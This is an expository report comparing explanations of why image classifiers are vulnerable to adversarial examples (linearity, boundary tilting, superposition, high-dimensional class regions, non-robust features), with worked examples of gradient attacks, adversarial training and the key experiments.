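# Why adversarial examples exist: superposition, linearity and non-robust features compared

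## What must a theory of adversarial examples explain?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (University of Idaho, *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024).

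*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. In 2013, researchers were surprised by how little an attacker had to change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" that year in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and Biggio and colleagues independently found the same fragility. Researchers have since attacked many other systems, including speech recognisers and malware detectors, but most of the work and most of the evidence about causes concern image classifiers.

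### Budgets, gradients and attacks

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x of a classifier f. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines x′ = x + δ as an adversarial example if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, and f(x′) ≠ f(x) while the true class stays the same. The attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

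‖δ‖ is the size of δ, usually measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 size is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squares. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to about 0.03. If every number changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 size is about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 permits that change too, but it also lets the attacker switch only three numbers from 0 to 1.

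Researchers limit the perturbation to a small size as a proxy for keeping the true class the same, but this proxy can fail. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right.

An attacker can find δ using the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each pixel changes. Suppose a toy image has three pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), and a classifier computes one score, or logit, for each of two classes: cat = 2x₁ + x₃ and dog = 4x₂. The logits are 1.7 and 1.6, so the classifier answers "cat". The softmax, a standard formula that turns logits into probabilities, gives cat about 52%. The gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit is (−2, 4, −1), so an attacker who wants "dog" should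 darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that move in small steps. Let the ℓ∞ budget be 0.05 and the step 0.02. After one step the pixels stand at (0.58, 0.42, 0.48), the logits are 1.64 for cat and 1.68 for dog, and the answer has already flipped. Two more steps would carry every pixel 0.06 from its starting value, which is over budget, so PGD pulls each one back to 0.05. The logits end at 1.55 and 1.80. In symbols, each ℓ∞ step is

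xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size, Π is the pull back into the budget, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class y. The toy classifier has the same gradient everywhere. A deep network does not, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. (The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, skips this and takes one step of the full size ε.)

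PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about that class of attacks, but it doesn't prove that no adversarial example remains. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget, therefore always depends on the attack used.

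The same group turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the data. Adversarial training solves a nested problem,

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of training images and then updates the network on the results.

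### Six facts

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list six phenomena that a theory of adversarial examples should explain. They favour superposition, but their list is fair to all the candidate theories.

Adversarial examples exist in essentially every neural network that anyone has attacked, and in far simpler models as well, so their cause cannot be peculiar to deep networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy, then cut that to 6.4% with FGSM at ε = 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the accuracy of a classifier with no hidden layers to 0.1% at ε = 0.25. Perturbations of this size are visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them without trouble.

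Adversarial perturbations look like static, even in a simple case where the strongest one can be computed exactly, so a flawed attack can't explain their appearance there. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a purely linear model, to tell 3s from 7s, then calculated the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but to a human eye it had nothing to do with 3s or 7s. Random noise has a very different effect, because random changes to many pixels tend to cancel along any fixed direction.

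A theory must also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, and why they transfer only partially. An input built to fool one model often fools another with a different architecture or different training data, and the two models often assign it the same wrong class. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD, its accuracy fell to 50.0%, but when they built the same attack on an independently trained copy, the original network's accuracy fell only to 64.2%.

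A theory must also explain why training a network to resist adversarial examples can reduce its accuracy on clean images. A wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% on clean images. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, and the network's accuracy against their strongest PGD attack at ε = 8/255 was still only 45.8%. Network size also mattered, since small networks that could learn the ordinary task collapsed under adversarial training and gave every image the same label. On MNIST, however, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, so a theory should not imply that robustness always requires a large loss of clean accuracy.

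Robust networks are easier for people to interpret, even though the training objective does not reward interpretability. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early on that the weights of their adversarially trained network became more localised and legible. Later researchers found that the input gradients of robust models line up with parts of the image that are meaningful to people, while those of ordinary models look like noise.

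The strangest result a theory must explain comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network only on attacked images, each labelled with the incorrect class the attacker had aimed for. The network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The first proposed explanation fits these facts poorly. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" scattered through the input space, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. A number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rationals arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that sorts irrational numbers correctly by sign and rational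 numbers wrongly. Such a classifier would pass nearly every test and still have errors arbitrarily close to every point. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that training produces these pockets because deep networks are highly non-linear. That is hard to reconcile with transfer, because two highly irregular functions would not be expected to be wrong in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues also looked along the attack direction and found broad, continuous stretches of error, where the analogy predicts fine pockets.

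### Three accounts, and two meanings of "feature"

Many replacements followed. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that some proposals blamed networks for being too non-linear and others for being too linear, and objects that none offered a simple explanation that could be tested experimentally. This report focuses on the accounts based on superposition, linearity and non-robust features.

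In Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity account, a network behaves almost linearly around any given input, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. When the input has thousands of coordinates, the total effect can be large even though no single change is visible.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. On their account, training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using these patterns. An adversarial example alters them, so the network errs by relying on features that do predict the label in unaltered data.

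*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first suggested that interference between features could explain adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis developed the idea, as did Stevinson and colleagues. On this account, a network encodes more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so the features overlap and activating one disturbs the readout of others. An attacker slightly activates many features, in combinations that ordinary inputs do not produce, until the disturbances add up to a wrong answer.

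These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they use "feature" in two senses. Ilyas and colleagues use the word for any function that takes an input and returns a number, such as how "furry" an image is. A feature in this sense, which we can call an input feature, exists whether or not any network computes it, and whether it is robust depends on the data and on what the attacker may change. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, but they roughly mean a property of the input that a network encodes as a direction in its hidden activations, the numbers that an intermediate layer passes on to the next. We can call this a represented feature, and it belongs to a particular network.

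Suppose a network encodes fur and stripes along two directions of length one, whose dot product is 0.3. Given an image of a striped deckchair, with stripes at strength 1 and no fur, the network's readout for fur is 0.3, all of it interference from the stripes. In a second network, where the two directions are perpendicular, the readout for fur on the same image is 0.

Ilyas and colleagues treat the fragility of a feature as a property of the dataset, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how a network encodes it. Both claims can be true only if they use "feature" in different senses. For example, fur may be a robust property of photographs even though faint stripes can easily change the first network's fur readout. That readout is itself a function from images to numbers, so it also counts as an input feature. The substantive question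 is whether such fragile readouts track patterns that predict labels in the data or arise only from how the network packs its features.

"Linear" also has different meanings in the linearity and superposition accounts. In the linearity account, it describes how the network's output responds to its input. Elhage and colleagues apply it to representations, meaning only that active features add together as directions in the hidden layer. They expect the features themselves to be non-linear functions of the input.

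### Sufficient, necessary and main causes

A cause is sufficient if it can produce adversarial examples without the other candidate causes. It is necessary if there are no adversarial examples without it. It is the main cause if it accounts for most of the vulnerability of the networks people use in practice.

Showing that a cause is sufficient for adversarial examples takes different evidence from showing that it is necessary. An experimenter can establish sufficiency in a toy model that contains the suspected cause and little else. A single counterexample refutes necessity. Logistic regression is a counterexample for superposition, because it has no hidden layer in which features could interfere, yet it misclassified 99% of attacked digits. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition suffices for vulnerability and say they have not shown that it is necessary. Ilyas and colleagues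 similarly allow, in a footnote, for adversarial examples that have nothing to do with non-robust features.

The claim that a mechanism is the main cause of adversarial examples is much harder to support, and the more ambitious papers make it. Goodfellow and colleagues call linear behaviour both "sufficient" and the "primary cause", but their attack on a linear model supports only the first description. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one causal factor and say they take seriously that it might be the primary one. They concede that they have no way to increase or decrease superposition in a real network, which they would need to do to test the stronger claim.

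Even that experiment could mislead. A network may have several causes of fragility, each sufficient on its own, and an attacker needs only the one that can be exploited with the smallest perturbation. Removing a different cause might barely change robust accuracy, but that would not show that the removed cause was harmless.

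## How can linearity make a classifier fragile?

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x + b, where b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can maximise these terms one at a time, adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. In symbols δ = ε·sign(w), and the score moves by

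w·δ = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No perturbation within the budget can move it further. The budget for each pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the shift in the score grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 pixel values. If m = 0.01 and ε = 2/255, changing one value by ε moves the score by about 0.00008, and changing all of them by ε in the right directions moves it by about 0.24. If the directions were chosen at random, the typical shift would be ε times the square root of the summed squared weights, or about 0.004 if all the weights have the same size. The aligned change therefore moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far. Unequal weights lower this ratio, to about 44 for weights drawn from a normal distribution. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under an attack that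 changes each pixel value by the same amount as the noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the term "accidental steganography" to describe how a linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but for a small enough change its loss is approximately linear:

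L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y)·δ.

If we replace w with the gradient of the loss, the same reasoning gives δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires one gradient computation. It is exact for a linear score, but for a deep network it assumes that the gradient at x still holds for a perturbation of size ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected neural networks to be linear enough to be fragile, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. A ReLU unit passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even with S-shaped sigmoid units, engineers tune the network so that the units mostly stay on the straight middle part of the curve.

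On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got these results with FGSM:

| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with ±ε noise on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | 17.9% | 81.4% |
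| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images at ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixels.

The noise-trained networks are a good control because random noise barely moves a linear score. The derivation therefore predicts that training on noise should teach a network almost nothing about resisting the attack, and the results matched this prediction. The RBF network tests the theory with a non-linear model. Its units respond only near a stored centre, so its confidence fades with distance, whereas a linear score keeps growing. It still made many mistakes, but with hardly any confidence. The researchers could not turn this into a practical defence, because every deeper model they built with enough of this non-linearity to resist attack fitted its training data badly.

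These experiments showed that a gradient-based attack that takes little compute works. They are weaker evidence that networks are linear, because FGSM succeeds whenever the loss is high enough at the edge of the perturbation budget, which can also happen with a curved function.

### The clean score grows as well

A shift of 0.24 changes the answer only if the clean score is within 0.24 of zero, and the derivation leaves out the clean score. This is the main objection Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The clean score w·x is also a sum of n terms, so it grows as fast as the shift does if pixels and weights keep their typical values as images get larger. If the clean score in the example above was 2, using four times as many pixels would raise it to 8 and the shift to 0.96, so the attack would change the score by 12%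 at both sizes.

Tanay and Griffin tested whether having more inputs makes a linear classifier more fragile. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and, at each size, trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate two classes with the widest possible gap. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier with 51 times as many inputs was therefore no more fragile.

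Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no new detail, so this result may not carry over to photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They trained separate networks at each size on three tasks: recognising seeds, recognising food, and identifying which of ten image generators had made a picture. They then measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change needed fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the image generators.

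These are squared changes, so the typical change to a pixel fell by a factor of about 2.4 to 5, while the number of inputs rose 39-fold. The required change would have fallen 39-fold if only the attack's effect had grown with n, and not at all if the clean score had grown at the same rate. Real networks lie between these two cases, so input size matters, but much less than the formula εmn alone suggests.

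The reason is still unresolved. According to several theorems, every classifier in high dimensions must have adversarial examples if each class is spread smoothly over the space of possible images. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the share of that space their image classes occupy shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Under those conditions, the theorem they examined does not guarantee adversarial examples. They could not tell whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry acting on real data or from the way neural networks are built.

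### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. In their 100 × 100 pixel images, the left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and then a person couldn't name the class either.

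This linear classifier has 10,000 inputs but is not easy to fool, so linearity in high dimensions does not guarantee fragility. This example refutes only the stronger reading of "sufficient", that every high-dimensional linear classifier is easy to fool.

Two linear classifiers can classify the same data identically but differ in how fragile they are. Suppose two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the data barely varies in the second coordinate. The rule "is x₁ positive?" separates them, and an attacker must move a point by 1 to cross the boundary. The rule "is x₁ + 10x₂ positive?" also separates them, but moving the first point to (1, −0.11) flips its class. The second boundary passes much closer to the data, and ordinary examples don't expose this weakness because they barely vary in x₂. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting.

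The amount of tilt can be measured by the angle θ between the weight vector and the line joining the averages of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between those averages, each lies at a distance from it of

½ · (distance between the averages) · cos θ.

As θ approaches a right angle, this distance goes to zero, but accuracy doesn't necessarily fall. For data with a million times more variance in one direction than in another, Tanay and Griffin calculated that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the class assigned to only 0.2% of the points.

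Overfitting can produce such a tilt. The researchers replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. An SVM that tolerated some training errors tilted by only about 3 degrees, but one that had to fit every training image tilted by about 87 degrees, which reduced the distance to the boundary to roughly a twentieth of the original. The perturbations that fooled this second SVM were barely visible and looked like static, much like those that fool deep networks.

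The same thing happened with real digits. As Tanay and Griffin relaxed the penalty that keeps an SVM's weights small, the tilt for 3s against 7s rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. The weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7 under a heavy penalty and like noise under a light one. Tanay and Griffin therefore dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that the perturbation for logistic regression has no visible connection to 3s or 7s. They see the difference between the two average digits in it, and doubt that such a large, recognizable perturbation explains the invisible ones that fool deep networks.

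They suggest instead that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of tilting caused by overfitting. Their only evidence is that the perturbations look alike. This explanation also fits poorly with transfer, since networks that overfit different training sets should not share their mistakes. But tilting doesn't depend on overfitting. In the digit experiment, test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, where the boundary had already tilted well away from the line between the averages. Up to that point, the directions that made the SVM easier to fool also made it more accurate.

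### How far does the linear approximation hold?

A ReLU network is linear in pieces. Each unit is on or off, and as long as none switches, the network computes one fixed linear function plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents EXACTLINE, an algorithm that finds every region a straight line passes through. It marks the points on the line where a unit in the first layer switches, then treats each segment between two marks as a new line and repeats the process for the next layer. This finds even the short segments that sampling points along the line could miss.

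They applied it to the lines between test images and the FGSM examples made from them. The lines crossed many regions, whereas the linearity account, as they read it, assumes that both ends of such a line lie in the same region. FGSM lines tended to cross somewhat more regions per unit of distance than lines in random directions. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of the FGSM rate to the random rate was 1.36, and for a quarter of the lines it was 0.99 or less.

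Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that the linearity argument doesn't require an image and its adversarial counterpart to lie in the same linear region, because neighbouring regions might have almost the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region on the path between the two. The average error was above 250%, so the network is not even approximately linear along that path.

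But a gradient has thousands of components, and FGSM depends only on the slope along its path. Halfway along, the gradient could have gained a part perpendicular to the path and 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. The error would then be 250%, but the loss would still be rising at the original rate. EXACTLINE therefore shows that the network is not globally linear, but the local gradient can still be useful.

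Newer measurements show how far an image can change before the gradient's linear prediction fails. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied seven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. They measured how far an image can move before the encoder's response differs from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. They report distances in gray levels, where one gray level is a typical change of 1/255 per pixel value. In random directions, the median distance ranged from 0.05 gray levels for one encoder to 0.31 for another. An attack that changes every pixel value by the common limit of 8/255 moves the image by eight gray levels. In each encoder's most sensitive direction, the prediction failed at even smaller distances, and at about one gray level the response was less than a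 fifth as large as predicted.

Gradient steps remain useful past that point. ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, takes one step of 0.357 gray levels along the sign of a gradient. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that ODIN's score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. They also tested DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly computes where the nearest class boundary would be if the network were linear and steps just past it. On a linear network, the first step would always succeed. On four ImageNet classifiers, it changed the answer for 8.5% to 39.4% of images, and DeepFool usually needed a few more steps. The need for repeated steps also explains why PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM.

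Adversarial training does not seem to make networks less linear, as it should if networks were fragile because they are "too linear". Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same distance in robustly trained networks than in ordinary ones, which means the robust networks were more linear by this measure. Szymkowiak and colleagues, using a different measure, found that adversarial training barely changed the linear range of an image encoder, which stayed at 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels. The encoder did become less steep, with its predicted response to a random change shrinking by a factor of about 40 between the smallest and largest training budgets. The linearity account therefore survives as a claim about slope. Ordinary networks respond steeply to small changes, and the gradient at an image points in a direction where thousands of those changes add up.

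### How much of image space does a class occupy?

A slope describes a network near one image. We can also study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, including images that no camera would take. Goodfellow and colleagues found an early hint that this set can be large. When they gave random noise to a maxout network trained on digits, it assigned a probability above one half to some digit 98.35% of the time, while the RBF network never did.

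Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, base an explanation of adversarial examples on a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with many images of pure noise and change each one by following the gradient of the class probability upwards until that probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the resulting images spread across.

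Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If nearly all the variance lies in one direction, it is close to 1.

The participation ratio is about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to such a class. On ImageNet, it is about 20 for photographs and more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for the images that a standard ResNet-50 assigns to a class. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gives a similar result whether the caption is "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks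 and people "exponential misalignment".

They argue that a set this extensive must pass close to every image. Imagine a flat set that extends through d of the D dimensions of image space, and pick an image at random. The set can't extend to meet the image in the other D − d dimensions, and each of those adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance, so the total is at least about (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072 this is about 509 when d = 20, but only 2 when d = 3,060. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of about 3. (If the set is also too narrow to reach the image in the d dimensions it does cover, that adds a further term.)

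If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from a public ranking of robust models. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of the photographs. In the few classes where the ratio was lowest, the sampled images began to look like horses, dogs and deer, but nearly all the others looked like noise.

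In the linearity account, Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the way a network's output changes around an image, and the vulnerability grows with the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues instead attribute them to the extent of a set, which training can shrink while the number of pixels stays fixed. Their argument doesn't require the network to be linear, so the short linear range of real networks doesn't count against it.

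These measurements have problems. Strictly speaking, the set of confidently classified images has all 3,072 dimensions for every one of these networks, robust or not, because a sufficiently tiny change to such an image leaves it confidently classified. The set of images a person would call a cat also has all 3,072, since a cat photograph with faint noise on it still shows a cat. The figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, which is a much narrower set. The sampling method also partly builds in the link between high dimension and short distance. The samples start as noise images, which already vary in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a small push, they stay close to the noise and keep its high participation ratio. Finally, robustness and dimension move together across the 18 networks, but nobody trained these networks to reduce the dimension, so adversarial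 training may change both without one causing the other.

Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classifier also shows that a large set is not enough to make a classifier fragile. The classifier is linear, so each class fills half of image space, and a random noise image lies very close to the boundary. Yet to move one of its real images into the other class, an attacker must change 5,000 pixels by half their range, a squared distance of 1,250. Salvatore and colleagues checked this point for real networks and found that the distance from noise images to the boundary closely tracked the distance from photographs. Unlike the toy classifier's boundary, those of real networks also run close to the photographs, and the size of the set doesn't explain why training puts them there.

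## What are non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers rely on non-robust features because these features improve accuracy, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. They say this reliance is why class boundaries run close to photographs.

### Useful and robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. After rescaling, each input feature f(x) has an average of 0 over the data and a variance of 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

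E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so a useful feature matches the label on average, and ρ measures how strongly. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may add to x. Here the attacker picks the most damaging δ for every image, and the feature must still match the label on average. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second test even at γ = 0. Under attack, its average match with the label turns negative.

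Suppose an image has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The second, x₂, is always 0.01 times the label, and we multiply it by 100 to give it a variance of 1. Then x₁ is 0.8-useful and 100x₂ is 1-useful. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.02 can lower these values to 0.78 and −1, so only the first feature is robust. A classifier trained for accuracy should still rely on the second, because it is never wrong on unaltered data. Robustness also depends on how large a change the attacker can make. If the limit were 0.005, the second feature's value would fall only to 0.5, and it would count as robust.

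Some features meet the definition but don't fit the idea behind it. One example is x₁ + 100x₃, where x₃ is an added third coordinate that is 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Before rescaling, this feature's average match with the label is 0.8 on ordinary data and −1.22 under the 0.02 attack. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although only the robust x₁ predicts the label and nearly all the fragility comes from the uninformative x₃. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow such mixtures, but argue that mixtures could not have produced their experimental results.

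### Two rebuilt training sets

Ilyas and colleagues could not delete features directly from a photograph, so they used trained networks to choose which ones to keep. To build their "robust dataset", they started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps so that the network's last hidden layer would respond to it as it did to x. They gave the result x's label. The network chooses a class using only its last hidden layer, so the new image should contain the features of x that the network uses. Any other features should come from the random starting image, which is unrelated to x's label.

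They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they built a "non-robust dataset" by the same procedure, but with an ordinarily trained network choosing the features. The results, with ℓ2 budgets, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
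| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Results with the robust dataset show that whether ordinary training produces a fragile network depends on the data. Changing only the training images, with the usual training method, raised adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.25 from about 4% to 48%. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered that figure by at most 2 points.

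The control rules out the possibility that rewriting the pixels alone makes networks robust. Images in the non-robust dataset still look like their random starting images, so most seem mislabelled to a person. Yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset, so the images don't merely encode the first network's weights.

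The network trained on the robust dataset was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.25 it kept 77% accuracy on its own training images, 62% on new images built the same way, and 48% on ordinary test photographs. Some of the loss therefore came from poor generalisation to new images, and some from the difference between rebuilt images and real ones.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments with ℓ∞ budgets and found a wider gap. Their network trained on a robust dataset had 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At ε = 8/255, the first network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network's was still 61.6%.

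To find out why, they used the network trained on the robust dataset to build a second robust dataset. If this network relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like the classes in their labels. But they mostly looked like their starting images, as in the non-robust dataset. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features are partly made of useful non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out again. This conclusion undercuts the original claim that the robust dataset effectively removes non-robust features. They also argue that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset. Stevinson and colleagues take a similar position in the superposition account.

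### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also built two datasets in which they kept every change to an image small, whereas they had set no limit for the non-robust dataset. They attacked each CIFAR-10 training image with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network assign it to a target class, then relabeled the image as that class. In one dataset they drew the targets at random. In the other the target was always the next class on the list, so every airplane was labeled "automobile" and every automobile "bird".

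They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, random targets gave the 63.3% accuracy mentioned earlier and fixed targets gave 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", the accuracies with an ℓ2 budget of 3 were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for the original data. Dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if each class had equally many test images, but training on either mislabelled set does not reward that answer.

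These results rule out the idea that the attacks exploited only accidents of the first network's training. If the first network had overfitted and given a large weight to a direction that is irrelevant in real photographs, the attacks would have pushed images along that direction. A second network trained on those images would have learned to rely on it and done no better than guessing on ordinary test photographs. It did much better, so the attacks must have added patterns that predict the labels of unaltered images. The same reasoning excludes mixtures like x₁ + 100x₃ as the explanation, because an attack would reverse only the x₃ part, which is useless on ordinary data.

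The fixed-target dataset is the stronger test, because with random targets even a robust feature can help the second network slightly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's average match with the new labels is zero. The attack then shifts the feature slightly towards each image's new label, which raises the match to 0.1. A network can learn from this weak signal and use what it learns to classify ordinary cats and dogs.

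With fixed targets, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". The robust feature's match with the label then starts at −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will label ordinary cats as dogs, which lowers its test accuracy. To score well on the test, it must rely on features that the attack reversed, even though the robust features also predict its training labels.

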